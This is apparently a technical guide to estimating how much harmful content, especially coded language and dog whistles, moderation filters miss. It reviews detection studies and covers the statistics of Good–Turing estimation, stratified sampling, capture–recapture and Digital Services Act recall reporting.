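A language model asked to reword a harmful message will paraphrase it, but probably won't use a particular group's codes. A tester has to collect those codes from real posts, along with innocent uses of the same words.

A test set needs innocent uses of code words because many of them are ordinary words. "Pot" can mean marijuana or a container for plants. If every "pot" in a test set refers to the drug, the tester won't notice if the filter also flags posts about gardening.

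A code's meaning also depends on who uses it. Most people understand "cosmopolitan" as a cocktail, but some understand it as a veiled, hostile reference to a minority. *IYKYK* (2025) asked experts on extremist groups to read examples of a word in use and judge whether it belonged to a particular group's in-group language. Ordinary annotators would probably have missed many of these words.

Coded posts aren't necessarily harmful. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) is a study of coded language in Chinese online reviews, and the phrase in its title is a disguised complaint about food. Vulnerable people also use codes to protect themselves. People checking posts therefore have to decide both whether a post is coded and whether it breaks the policy.

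Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* that when a platform bans a euphemism, the group using it only needs to invent another. They add that some users may not be hiding anything, since "pot" may just be the normal word on a drug forum.

### Finding codes by filling in blanks

Zhu and colleagues developed a method that starts from plain terms, such as the formal names of drugs, and looks for other words that people use in the same contexts. It uses BERT, a small language model trained to guess missing words, which they trained further on posts from the forums they studied.

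The program finds every sentence containing a plain term and blanks the term out. "The police caught him selling marijuana" becomes "The police caught him selling ____".

The program then discards sentences that reveal little about drug vocabulary, such as "Why is it so hard to find ____?", which almost any noun could complete. It keeps a sentence only if BERT ranks at least one of the plain terms among the five most likely words for the blank.

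In the last step, BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling each remaining blank. The program adds up each word's probabilities across all the sentences and ranks the words by their totals. If "weed" gets 0.10 in one sentence and 0.04 in another, those two sentences add 0.14 to its total.

The researchers tried this on about 1.3 million Reddit posts about drugs and online drug markets, 310,898 texts about weapons, and 2.9 million posts from Gab, which they searched for sexual terms. They checked the ranked words against existing lists, including one that the US Drug Enforcement Administration compiled for police. The table gives the share of top-ranked words that were on the lists:

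| Words checked | Drugs | Weapons | Sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| First 100 | 36% | 20% | 19% |
| First 100, keeping uninformative sentences | 26% | 15% | 15% |

The real precision is somewhat higher, because the lists are incomplete. The researchers checked ten of the highest-ranked drug words that weren't on the list and counted only five as mistakes.

These figures don't measure how many codes the method missed. Zhu and colleagues decided they couldn't measure recall, because some listed codes never appeared in the posts and others may have appeared only in their innocent sense. For example, "chicken" is on the drug list, but people on a drug forum may also use the word to mean the food.

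They also tested whether euphemisms lower a filter's scores. They took 1,000 random sentences containing plain terms, replaced each term with a euphemism, and compared the average toxicity scores from Perspective:

| | Drugs | Weapons | Sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain term | 0.209 | 0.235 | 0.612 |
| Euphemism | 0.178 | 0.232 | 0.522 |

Zhu and colleagues offer fairly weak evidence for their conclusion that euphemisms could help posts escape moderation. The drug and weapon sentences scored low even in plain words, probably because Perspective measures toxicity rather than illegal trade, so a filter using it would have passed most of them anyway. The drop in score for sexual terms matters more because it starts near the thresholds operators often use. But averages don't show how many sentences crossed a threshold. Measuring that would require comparing the filter's verdicts on each sentence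 with and without the euphemism.

### Finding dog whistles from other dog whistles

In early experiments on hate speech, Zhu and colleagues' method produced many false matches. They suspect this is because people use slurs loosely and interchangeably with swearwords, whereas "pot" always means marijuana.

Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2025), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, built a benchmark for this harder case. A program receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in them, and has to find the other four-fifths. Because the researchers know which codes are there to find, they can calculate recall. There are three collections:

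- The Reddit collection has 16,000 posts, and GPT-4 had identified a dog whistle in every one.
- The Gab collection has about 300,000 posts from a site where dog whistles are common.
- The Twitter collection has 7 million tweets from 2017 to 2022. One million of them contain a word or phrase from a list of about 340 known dog whistles.

The researchers also built their own discovery method, EarShot. It converts each post into a vector, then finds the post with the most similar vector for every post containing one of the given dog whistles. This can find posts on the same theme even when they share no words. One version then asks a language model to list any dog whistles in the posts it found. A cheaper version keeps only the posts that a hate speech classifier or language model flags, then uses a keyword program to pick out their most distinctive words.

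Each cell gives the share of known codes that the method missed, then its precision:

| Method | Reddit | Gab | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 99.6% / 2.0% | 90.5% / 0.2% | 98.5% / 0.5% |
| EarShot, classifier and keywords | 86.6% / 14.9% | 98.4% / 14.8% | 98.5% / 10.0% |
| EarShot, asking Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4% / 14.6% | 78.6% / 2.4% | 39.7% / 0.9% |

Across the versions tested, Zhu and colleagues' method missed between 90.5% and 99.6% of the known codes. EarShot usually missed between 40% and 98.5%, although one version using Llama 2 13B found none on Twitter. The version that found the most on Twitter produced over 100 wrong suggestions for each correct one. In a 2024 preprint, Sasse and colleagues said scores like these were too low for real-world use.

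The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method. Sasse and colleagues gave it dog whistles instead of plain terms, and didn't train its language model further on the posts. They also tested a version that can suggest only single tokens, but many dog whistles are phrases.

The Gab percentages may be wrong. The paper reports 77 known codes in those posts, which would leave about 62 to find, but the percentages fit a total of 243. The researchers selected the million tweets in the Twitter collection by matching words, without checking what the words meant. They argue that dog whistles are distinctive enough for this to cause few errors, but their list includes ordinary terms such as "Google", "butterfly" and "public school".

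EarShot's language models were small and are now at least two years old, so current ones would probably find more. But the list of dog whistles was already public in 2023, so the models may have seen it in training, which could help explain why EarShot's best versions mostly found older, well-known codes. Sasse and colleagues report that recent codes were harder to find and that no model found the emoji codes.

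### Recognising codes in individual posts

A filter doesn't need to discover every code in a collection. It only has to recognise that the post in front of it is coded, and newer models do this fairly well in English. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, had two trained annotators label 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, all written between October 2025 and May 2026. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each post was coded, with and without a description of 11 types of code in its prompt. These are its miss rates for four of the types:

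| Type of code | No description | With description |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis and symbols | 17% | 7% |
| Altered spelling | 21% | 6% |
| Hints and roundabout descriptions | 35% | 24% |
| Ordinary expressions with a new meaning | 44% | 29% |

The published averages imply that the description lowered GPT-5.4's overall miss rate from about 40% to 22%, but raised false alarms from about 7% to 10% of uncoded posts. The miss rates measure how often the model missed a code. They don't measure how often it missed harm, since many of the coded posts may have been harmless.

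The same model did much worse on 800 Chinese reviews. Judging from the averages, it missed about 83% of the coded reviews without the description and 58% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed about 46% without the description and 21% with it. A miss rate measured in one language or community may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in another.

Firoozfar and colleagues also trained some simpler classifiers on the English posts. They never split posts collected with the same keyword between the training and test data, so that a classifier couldn't score well by memorising codes. The simpler classifiers were right about 68% of the time, compared with 55% for calling every post uncoded.

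### Estimating the codes not yet collected

Any collection of codes is incomplete, but the codes that appear only once give an idea of how much is missing. Suppose the messaging service collects 500 coded posts, each containing one code, and 40 of the codes appear exactly once.

Imagine removing one post from the collection. If its code appears in another post, the remaining 499 posts already cover it. If not, the removed post would have been a surprise. This is true of 40 of the 500 posts, so about 8% of further coded posts should use a code that isn't in the collection. This is the Good–Turing estimate:

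share of further posts with an unseen code ≈ codes seen exactly once / posts collected

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed the Good-Turing estimator while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives a limit of 0.4 percentage points on its average error for 500 posts. The error in any one sample can be much larger. If another 18 codes appeared exactly twice, an approximate 95% interval would be 5% to 11%.

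The 8% is a share of posts, not of codes. The missing codes could be ten moderately rare ones or hundreds that hardly anyone uses. A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new codes a further sample will contain. If the new sample is t times the size of the old one, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the numbers of codes seen once, twice and three times, the formula is:

new codes ≈ t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

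If a sample of 500 posts contains 40 codes that appear once, 18 that appear twice and 10 that appear three times, 250 more posts should contain about 20 − 4.5 + 1.25, or 17, new codes, ignoring the small later terms. Here t, the ratio of new posts to original posts, is 0.5. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) warns that the estimate can become unstable when t is above 1. For 2,500 more posts (t = 5), the first three terms are 200, −450 and 1,250, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how many codes appeared several times, and those counts are small.

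Good–Turing assumes that the collected posts are a random sample of all coded posts. If a filter found them, the estimate is too low, because it only covers posts the filter can find. Suppose the estimate is 8%, but the filter flags only half of all coded posts, and 40% of those it passes use codes missing from the collection. The true share is the average of 8% and 40%, or 24%. Searching for a fixed list of codes is even worse. Once every code on the list has turned up at least twice, the estimate is zero, however many other codes people are using. The million tweets that Sasse and colleagues selected with a list would have this problem.

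A random sample doesn't fully solve the problem, since human readers also miss codes they don't know. Reposts lower the estimate too. If ten people copy one message, its code no longer counts as seen once, even though the ten copies provide little more information than one. The tester can reduce this effect by keeping only one copy of each message.

### Combining miss rates by form

To get an overall miss rate from separate tests of explicit, paraphrased and coded messages, the tester weights each result by that form's share of all harmful messages. Suppose the filter misses 10% of explicit messages, 30% of paraphrased ones and 70% of coded ones:

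| Mix (explicit / paraphrased / coded) | Calculation | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 7% + 6% + 7% | 20% |
| 40% / 30% / 30% | 4% + 9% + 21% | 34% |

The test can't show which mix applies, so the tester also has to measure the mix in a random sample that includes messages the filter passed.

The mix among flagged messages is misleading because the filter misses much of the disguised content. With the second mix, the filter catches 36 explicit, 21 paraphrased and 9 coded messages out of every 100 harmful ones. The flagged messages are therefore 55% explicit, 32% paraphrased and 14% coded. Using those shares as weights gives an overall miss rate of about 25% instead of 34%.

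Research collections are no better a source for the mix of coded and uncoded posts. In Firoozfar and colleagues' data, 44.8% of the posts are coded, but the researchers deliberately included many posts containing likely codes.

The miss rate for coded messages also needs a correction, because the test contains only codes that someone has collected. If 8% of coded messages use other codes and the filter misses all of them, its miss rate for coded messages is 0.92 × 70% + 8%, or about 72%. If 24% use other codes, the rate is about 77%. Small samples add more uncertainty. If the 70% comes from 50 coded messages, its 95% interval is 56% to 81%. That range alone puts the overall miss rate for the second mix between 30% and 37%.

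### Dating and repeating the test

Coded spellings change over time, and so does how often people use them. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied over two million Instagram posts from a community that promotes eating disorders. Instagram had banned searches for some of the community's tags and added warnings to others, as *Thyghgapp* describes. Stewart and colleagues found that altered spellings became more common over time and moved further from the original words. An unchanged filter that recognised the early spellings could therefore have missed more and more posts.

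Some communities coin new words faster than others. *Jointly modelling the evolution of social structure and language in online communities* (2024) cites research showing that the manosphere, a group of online communities hostile to feminism, coins words faster than other extremist groups. One 2019 list had more than 36 new hateful words for women. In videos, sounds and images change as well as words, according to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026). None of these studies measures how long a typical code stays in use, so they don't show how often to repeat a test.

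Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tried to measure the effect on classifiers by scoring 20 models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and most of the other models' scores also fell. The researchers argue that the models relied on older meanings of words. But the share of hateful posts seems to have fallen too, from about 50% to 29%, judging by the scores of a model that called every post harmless. F1 drops when hateful posts become rarer, even if a filter catches the same share of them. GPT-4o caught about 81% of hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022, based on a calculation from the published scores.

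Their second experiment is better evidence that new words matter. It used 341 pairs of sentences that differed only in one word, which was established in one sentence and recent in the other but had the same meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so on 9.4% and Perspective on 2.9%. These percentages aren't miss rates, though, and many of the new words were harmless, such as "doomscrolling".

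A tester can measure changes in coded language by recording when each post was written, keeping the old test set, and collecting a new one in the same way every few months. The measure is the share of new coded posts whose codes are missing from the old set. If the Good–Turing estimate of that share was 8% and the new sample has 25%, either the codes have changed or the first sample was biased.

Running old and new filters on both sets separates changes in the filter from changes in the language. The messaging service's miss rates for coded messages might be:

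| | January filter | July filter |
|---|---|---|
| January messages | 60% | 40% |
| July messages | 75% | 60% |

The July messages were harder, and the January filter would have missed 75% of them. A tester who ran only the current filter on current messages would see a 60% miss rate both times and wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. A tester with only the January messages would mistakenly report that the miss rate had fallen to 40%.

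## Estimating missed harm by sampling what the filter let through

The messaging service's reviewers can read all 250 flagged messages, but not the 99,750 that passed. To estimate how many of those are harmful, they label a random sample and scale up the result:

estimated misses = harmful share of the sample × number of items passed

miss rate = estimated misses / (estimated misses + confirmed catches)

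Suppose they label 2,000 of the passed messages and find 6 harmful ones, or 0.3%. Applied to all 99,750 passed messages, that share gives about 300 misses. With 200 confirmed catches, the estimated miss rate is 300 / 500, or 60%. But the estimate is based on only 6 harmful messages, so the 95% interval for the harmful share is wide, from 0.14% to 0.65%. The filter may therefore have missed about 140 to 650 harmful messages, for a miss rate between 41% and 77%.

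Wei and colleagues tested this method with their ten-keyword filter on Civil Comments. People had already labelled every comment, so the researchers could hide the labels, reveal only those in a sample, and check the estimate against the true figure. The filter removed about 57,000 comments, of which 58%, or 33,000, were toxic. Of the 1.64 million comments it passed, 4.1%, or about 67,000, were toxic. The filter therefore missed 67% of the roughly 100,000 toxic comments.

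A tester who didn't know the 4.1% figure could expect to estimate it to within a fifth of its value, between 3.3% and 4.9%, by labelling about 2,250 of the passed comments. That would put the miss rate between 62% and 71%.

### How many labels it takes

The number of labels needed depends mostly on how rare harm is among the passed items. If p is the harmful share and r is the acceptable error relative to p, the number is approximately:

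n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (r² × p)

The 1.96 gives 95% confidence. Wei and colleagues calculated these values:

| Harmful share of passed items | Within 20% | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
| 5.9% | 1,532 | 6,127 | 24,508 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 | 152,122 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 | 1,535,047 |

Each sample in the "within 20%" column should contain roughly 90 harmful items, because the tester needs about that many however rare they are. When they are rarer, the tester has to read far more harmless items to find them. The study's annotator labelled about 600 comments an hour, so 96,000 labels would take 160 hours, for one type of harm in one language.

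A sample that looks large can still contain too few harmful items to be useful. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) reports a check of 133 popular Bluesky posts, of which a first classifier had flagged 33 and passed 100. Only three of the 133 were hateful, and the classifier under test caught one of them. Its accuracy was 97.7%, the same as if it had called every post harmless. Catching one of three gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 6% to 79%. The researchers considered their own intervals too wide to be informative and kept checking posts by hand.

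### Stratified sampling

Most passed messages are plainly harmless, so a random sample spends most of the reviewers' time on them. Stratified sampling reduces this waste. The tester divides the passed items into groups, usually by the score from a second classifier, and samples each group separately. The overall harmful share is the average of the groups' shares, weighted by size:

p = Σ (N_h / N) × p_h

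N_h is the number of passed items in group h, N is the total number passed, and p_h is the harmful share of the sample from that group. The service's results might look like this:

| Score from second classifier | Messages passed | Labelled | Harmful | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 300 | 60 | 200 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 700 | 6 | 77 |
| Low | 89,750 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 99,750 | 2,000 | 66 | 277 |

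The estimated miss rate is 277 / 477, or 58%. Without the weights, 66 harmful messages in 2,000 would give an estimate of 3.3% for the share of passed messages that were harmful, more than ten times the weighted figure of 0.28%.

The second classifier doesn't need to be accurate, because it only sorts messages into groups, and people decide whether each message is harmful. A poor classifier makes the groups less distinct, so the tester needs more labels, but it doesn't bias the estimate.

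For a fixed total number of labels, the estimate is most precise when each group's share is proportional to N_h × √(p_h × (1 − p_h)). Larger groups and groups with a more even mix of harmful and harmless items get more labels. A group of almost entirely harmless items needs few labels for its size.

The tester doesn't know p_h in advance, so Wei and colleagues used pilot allocation. They first labelled 50 comments from each group, used the results to estimate each p_h, and then divided the remaining labels according to the formula. When estimating p_h, they added one imaginary harmful comment and one imaginary harmless one to each pilot sample, because otherwise a group with no harmful comments in its first 50 would have received no more labels.

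They compared how many labels each method needed to estimate the 4.1% to within a fifth, using eight groups of equal size:

| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,247 |
| Groups from a simple word-based classifier | 1,242 |
| Groups from RoBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder | 940 |
| RoBERTa with ideal groups and allocation | 353 |

RoBERTa reduced the labelling by 58%. The last row is only a theoretical limit, because finding the ideal groups requires the labels the tester is trying to avoid collecting. More groups didn't always help, since each needed its own pilot sample.

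### Personal attacks on Reddit

Wei and colleagues then applied the method to real moderation. They collected comments from December 2022 in six Reddit communities and labelled personal attacks among the comments that were still visible, using eight groups and 50 labels per group. The classifier that formed the groups was trained on a different community, r/changemyview, but they calculated that it would still reduce the labels needed by 15% to 42%.

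| Community | Comments removed | Attacks among visible comments | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 0.77% | 7.00% | 10% |
| r/AskReddit | 0.70% | 4.75% | 13% |
| r/wow | 0.75% | 4.25% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 0.89% | 4.00% | 18% |
| r/sex | 2.06% | 3.00% | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 7.65% | 1.50% | 84% |

The researchers couldn't read the removed comments, so they counted every one as a personal attack. The last column is therefore an upper bound on recall. Even on that assumption, moderators of r/politics left up about 90% of attacks, so the assumption hardly affects the conclusion there. It matters much more for r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many off-topic comments. If only a tenth of the removed comments there were attacks, recall would be about 36%.

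These bounds also have sampling error, probably more than the paper reports. For r/politics, it gives a 95% interval of 9.2% to 10.7%. But the 7% corresponds to 28 attacks in 400 labels, and a simple random sample with that result would give an interval of roughly 7% to 14% for the bound. Stratification should narrow this only slightly, because by the paper's calculation it takes 1,033 labels to get within a fifth of the true share. For r/legaladvice, with 6 attacks in 400 labels, the interval would be about 72% to 92% instead of the published 81% to 86%.

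The figures describe moderation as a whole, so they don't give a miss rate for Reddit's filters. Some removals were probably automatic and others made by volunteer moderators, and the data don't distinguish between them.

### Why coded messages are hard to sample

In the invented service's stratified sample, reviewers found nothing harmful among 1,000 low-scoring messages. This gives an estimate of zero for the whole group of 89,750, but the messages they didn't review could still include harmful ones. Coded messages are especially likely to be in this group, because a classifier that doesn't recognise a code scores the message about the same as ordinary conversation.

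When reviewers label n items and find none harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3/n. This limit is the share p at which a sample of n items would have a 5% chance of containing no harmful ones, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Labels with no harmful items | Upper limit on harmful share | Possible misses per million items |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
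| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If a filter has caught 5,000 harmful items and reviewers find none in a sample of 300 from the million items it passed, the filter could still have missed as many as 10,000 of 15,000 harmful items, a miss rate of 67%.

The 1,000 labels from the service's low-scoring group included no harmful items, but the group could still contain about 270 misses, nearly as many as the 277 estimated from all three groups. The usual formula for a stratified confidence interval leaves out this uncertainty because it calculates each group's uncertainty from the harmful share found in its sample, which here is zero. For the table above, the formula gives about 200 to 350 misses, which would be reasonable only if the low-scoring group really were almost free of harm.

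Stratified sampling is still unbiased here, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true number over many samples. Suppose the low-scoring group contains 19 harmful messages. About four samples in five would include none of them, making the estimate for the group zero, which is 19 too low. Each harmful message that a sample did include would add about 90 misses to the estimate, so no single sample of this size could give an estimate close to 19.

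The tester can improve the estimate by putting messages with suspected code words in a separate group. If 500 low-scoring messages contain a word from the service's list of codes, reviewers can read all 500. This is legitimate because the tester forms the group before anyone labels the messages. But it only helps with codes already on the list. Messages with other codes stay in the low-scoring group, and finding them requires many more labels from reviewers who would recognise the codes.

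Large platforms have the same difficulty with any rare violation. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describe how Facebook estimated the violations left after filtering. For some policies, 1 item in 10,000 or 100,000 broke the rules, and reviewers could label about 1,000 items per policy each day. At 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 items would contain no violations on about nine days out of ten. For such policies, Facebook reported an upper limit instead of a single estimate.

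It had previously calculated this limit by bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the labelled items and measures how much the result varies. If the labelled items include no violations, neither do the new samples, so the upper limit is zero. Torabi and colleagues instead divided items into score groups and started each group with a small fraction of an imaginary violation, so the limit could never be zero. They also pooled up to 30 days of labels, although pooling makes a sudden rise harder to notice.

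They tested the new method on simulated labels. For a policy with 3 violations in 10,000 items, its upper limits were about as reliable as intended once it had 20,000 labels, while bootstrapped limits were more often too low. For a second policy, the new method needed 50,000 labels to be that reliable, and bootstrapping needed at least 100,000. The simulations assumed a relationship between scores and violations that experts had worked out from past data, so they don't show how well the method would work on a new code that the classifier scores as harmless.

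### An audit of one day on Twitter

The largest study of this kind is an audit of Twitter, now called X. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) sampled 540,000 original tweets, across eight languages and four countries, from all 375 million public tweets and retweets in a 24-hour period in September 2022. Three native speakers labelled each sampled tweet according to Twitter's hate speech policy.

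The random samples for the eight languages contained 240,000 tweets, of which 706, or 0.29%, were hateful. The share ranged from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. The Portuguese sample contained only 32 hateful tweets out of 30,000 labeled. Scaling up these results suggests that people posted about 225,000 hateful tweets in these languages that day, with a 95% interval of 202,000 to 250,000.

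The researchers then ran existing hate speech classifiers on the samples, and Perspective performed best in all eight languages. About half of the hateful tweets had Perspective scores in the top 3.2%. In 100,000 tweets with 290 hateful ones, the top 3,200 would contain about 145 of them. A filter that flagged all 3,200 would miss half the hateful tweets, and fewer than 5% of its flags would be right. Many of the highest-scoring false alarms were offensive tweets that insulted someone without attacking a protected group.

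The other 145 hateful tweets would be spread among the remaining 96,800, or about 1 in 670. Estimating that share to within a fifth of its true value would take about 64,000 randomly sampled labels. Scores can therefore help reviewers find hate quickly, but estimating how much remains can still require a lot of labeling.

Tonneau and colleagues also gave the tweets to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a definition of hate speech. The model caught a large share of the hateful tweets but with very low precision, which is hard to avoid when harm is this rare. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better.

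### Missing a message and leaving it up

Tonneau and colleagues found that about 80% of the hateful tweets were still available five months after they collected them. That figure is not the miss rate of Twitter's classifiers, because a platform can detect a tweet and still leave it up if moderators never review it or if they decide it doesn't break the rules.

The share left up combines the two kinds of failure:

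share left up = miss rate + (1 − miss rate) × share of detected items left up

Twitter would leave up 80% of hateful tweets if its classifiers missed 30% and it left up 71% of those they detected. The result would be the same if the classifiers missed 75% and Twitter left up 20% of the rest. In the first case, Twitter mainly needs more moderators or more willingness to act, while in the second it needs better classifiers. The researchers can't tell which case applies because they had no access to Twitter's scores or review records.

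The 20% that disappeared doesn't measure detection either. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 8.6% of the hateful tweets. The other 11.8% had disappeared individually, and their authors may have deleted some of them. The suspensions may have had causes other than the hateful tweets, since Twitter suspended users who had posted one in the sample at about the same rate (8.4%) as those who hadn't (8.2%). Hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than comparable tweets, with an interval of −0.4 to 5.6. The data would also miss any tweets Twitter removed in the ten minutes before the researchers collected them.

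Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources rather than because of technical limits. They support this with a simulation in which moderators read the tweets with the highest combination of hate score and early engagement (likes, replies and reposts in the first ten minutes). With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, the simulated moderators prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% across all eight languages would have cost about 7.9% of the company's annual revenue, or 1.3% for English alone.

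The simulation supports the paper's conclusion better for engagement with hateful tweets than for the tweets themselves. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no early engagement, and the most popular 11% received 80% of it, so a system that caught only that 11% would miss 89% of hateful tweets but only 20% of the engagement. Having moderators review 80% of the hateful tweets would have cost 16.6% of revenue, largely because classifiers ranked many of them too low. The simulation also assumes that moderators recognise and remove every hateful tweet they read.

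### Samples that leave some items out

A tester can sample some items more heavily than others, as long as every item has a known chance of selection above zero. Each labelled item is then weighted by one divided by its chance of selection. If reviewers read one message in ten from one group and one in a hundred from another, a harmful message counts as 10 in the first group and 100 in the second.

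Weighting cannot recover items that had no chance of selection. Tonneau and colleagues drew a second sample in which a tweet's chance of selection was proportional to its early engagement. Tweets without any engagement could never enter this sample, so it could measure people's exposure to hate but not the number of hateful tweets, which they estimated from the random sample.

Labelling only flagged or reported items causes the same problem. Suppose users of the messaging service report 60 of the 300 harmful messages that the filter missed, and reviewers label only flagged and reported messages. The reviewers never see the other 240 misses. They count 260 harmful messages, 200 of which the filter caught, so its recall appears to be 77% when it is actually 40% (200 of 500).

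The error is likely to be worse for coded messages, since the people exchanging them are unlikely to report each other. If reports become rarer as people switch to codes, apparent recall can rise while true recall falls. Testing a new filter on harmful messages that the old one caught is similarly misleading, because those messages contain few of the wordings that the old filter missed. The test therefore can't show whether the new filter handles those wordings better.

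Reported content may deserve a separate measurement. Wei and colleagues point out that under the Digital Services Act, platforms can become liable for illegal content if they don't act promptly after someone reports it. Recall on reported items shows how well a platform handles those reports, but it can't replace a sample of everything that stayed up.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

When Wei and colleagues argued that platforms should report precision and recall under the Digital Services Act, the draft templates for those reports included only an accuracy rate and an error rate. The final rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), require accuracy, precision and recall.

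Platforms have had to use these templates since 1 July 2025. They must report the figures separately for each moderation system, such as each classifier. Very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) report every six months and also break the figures down by official EU language. Others report once a year, and most small companies are exempt.

The miss rate is 100% minus recall. The instructions specify recall "for automatically removed content", but taken literally, this would always be 100%, because a set of only removed items contains no misses. A platform has to include some items that stayed up, and the instructions don't specify which. Using a random sample of everything posted could give a very different result from using only items that users reported.

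Platforms must describe the method and inputs behind their figures, which should reveal such choices. But the instructions for these fields don't require a random sample, a minimum number of labels or a confidence interval. The instructions mention the miss rate and the false omission rate only as examples of further indicators a platform may describe.

The rules also require a measure of users' exposure to illegal or rule-breaking content, such as its share of all views. To estimate this, a platform has to look at content that its filters let through, so this measure is closer to a measurement of missed harm than accuracy is. But an outsider can't calculate a miss rate from the share of views and the number of removed posts, because the share is based on views rather than posts.

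The EU's public database of moderation decisions records only the actions that platforms took, so it contains nothing about harmful posts on which no platform acted. Trujillo and colleagues collected the 630 million records that eight platforms had submitted for the second half of 2025, and none of them include the content itself. To measure what platforms missed, outside researchers need access to the posts that stayed up. Tonneau and colleagues had that access only because their data came from 2022, when Twitter still allowed researchers to collect public tweets on a large scale.

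## Estimating misses from overlapping detectors and imperfect judges

When harm is rare, random sampling takes thousands of labels. Capture–recapture needs fewer because reviewers read only the messages that at least one of two detectors flagged. The method comes from counting animals, and Webster and Kemp (2013), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to an 1896 estimate of how many fish migrated into Denmark's Limfjord.

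### Counting with two detectors

The messaging service's filter catches 200 harmful messages in a day. Suppose a second detector, run on the same messages, finds 100 harmful ones, and 40 of them are among the filter's 200. The filter therefore caught 40% of what the second detector found. If it also caught 40% of all harmful messages, there are 200 / 0.4, or 500, in total. When the detectors find A and B harmful items and share C, the formula is:

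estimated total = A × B / C

A single detector's count isn't enough to estimate how many harmful messages it missed. A filter that catches 200 may have caught every harmful message there was, or only 200 of 1,000. Gadrich and Katriel (2017) explain this problem for factory inspections in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*.

The formula assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that one finding a message doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. It also assumes that all harmful messages are equally easy to find. People have to confirm the flags, since false alarms would distort all three counts. Both detectors must also cover the same messages. If the filter blocks messages before delivery, user reports can't serve as the second detector, because users can't report messages they never received. The overlap would then be close to zero, which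 would make the estimate very large.

A small overlap also makes the estimate imprecise. Webster and Kemp describe a medical review in which one author found 177 relevant papers and another found 265, with 171 in common. Their refined version of the formula estimates that they both missed only about 4 papers. For two epidemiological lists with 323 and 101 entries but only 3 in common, it estimates a total of about 11,000, with a standard deviation of about 7,600.

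### When both detectors miss the same messages

Suppose there are 1,000 harmful messages, 800 explicit and 200 coded. The first detector finds 90% of the explicit messages and 5% of the coded ones, and the second finds 80% and 5%. Within each type, the detectors are independent:

| | Explicit | Coded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| First detector finds | 720 | 10 | 730 |
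| Second detector finds | 640 | 10 | 650 |
| Both find (average) | 576 | 0.5 | 576.5 |

The estimated total is 730 × 650 / 576.5, or about 823, so the first detector's recall appears to be 89% when it is actually 73%. About 197 messages were missed by both detectors, but the estimate implies only about 20.

The error arises because the method measures the first detector's recall only on the items the second detector finds, and 98% of those items are explicit. Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails worst when one group of items is much harder to find, because both searchers then overestimate how much they have found.

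Estimating explicit and coded messages separately would solve the problem in theory, but the two detectors would usually have at most one coded message in common. With one in common, the estimate for coded messages is 10 × 10 / 1, or 100, and with none it is infinite.

### Choosing a second detector and adding a third

The second detector doesn't have to find many messages, but it should find explicit and coded ones at similar rates. With the same first detector, different second detectors would give these results:

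| Second detector finds (explicit / coded) | Estimated total | First detector's apparent recall |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 5% | 823 | 89% |
| 80% / 40% | 906 | 81% |
| 50% / 50% | 1,000 | 73% |
| 40% / 60% | 1,092 | 67% |

The detector in the third row yields the correct estimate even though it misses half of all harmful messages. The detector in the last row catches coded messages better than explicit ones, so it overlaps too little with the first detector and the estimate is too high. A keyword list paired with a classifier trained on overt insults would probably produce a result like the first row's. A classifier paired with reviewers who know the group's codes would produce a better estimate.

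Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* that the only sure way to make the second detector independent is to use a random sample that people label, which they call an "anchor stream". Their example is a university that adds tests of randomly chosen students to its voluntary COVID-19 testing, which mostly attracts people with symptoms. For a filter, this brings back the labeling work that random sampling requires.

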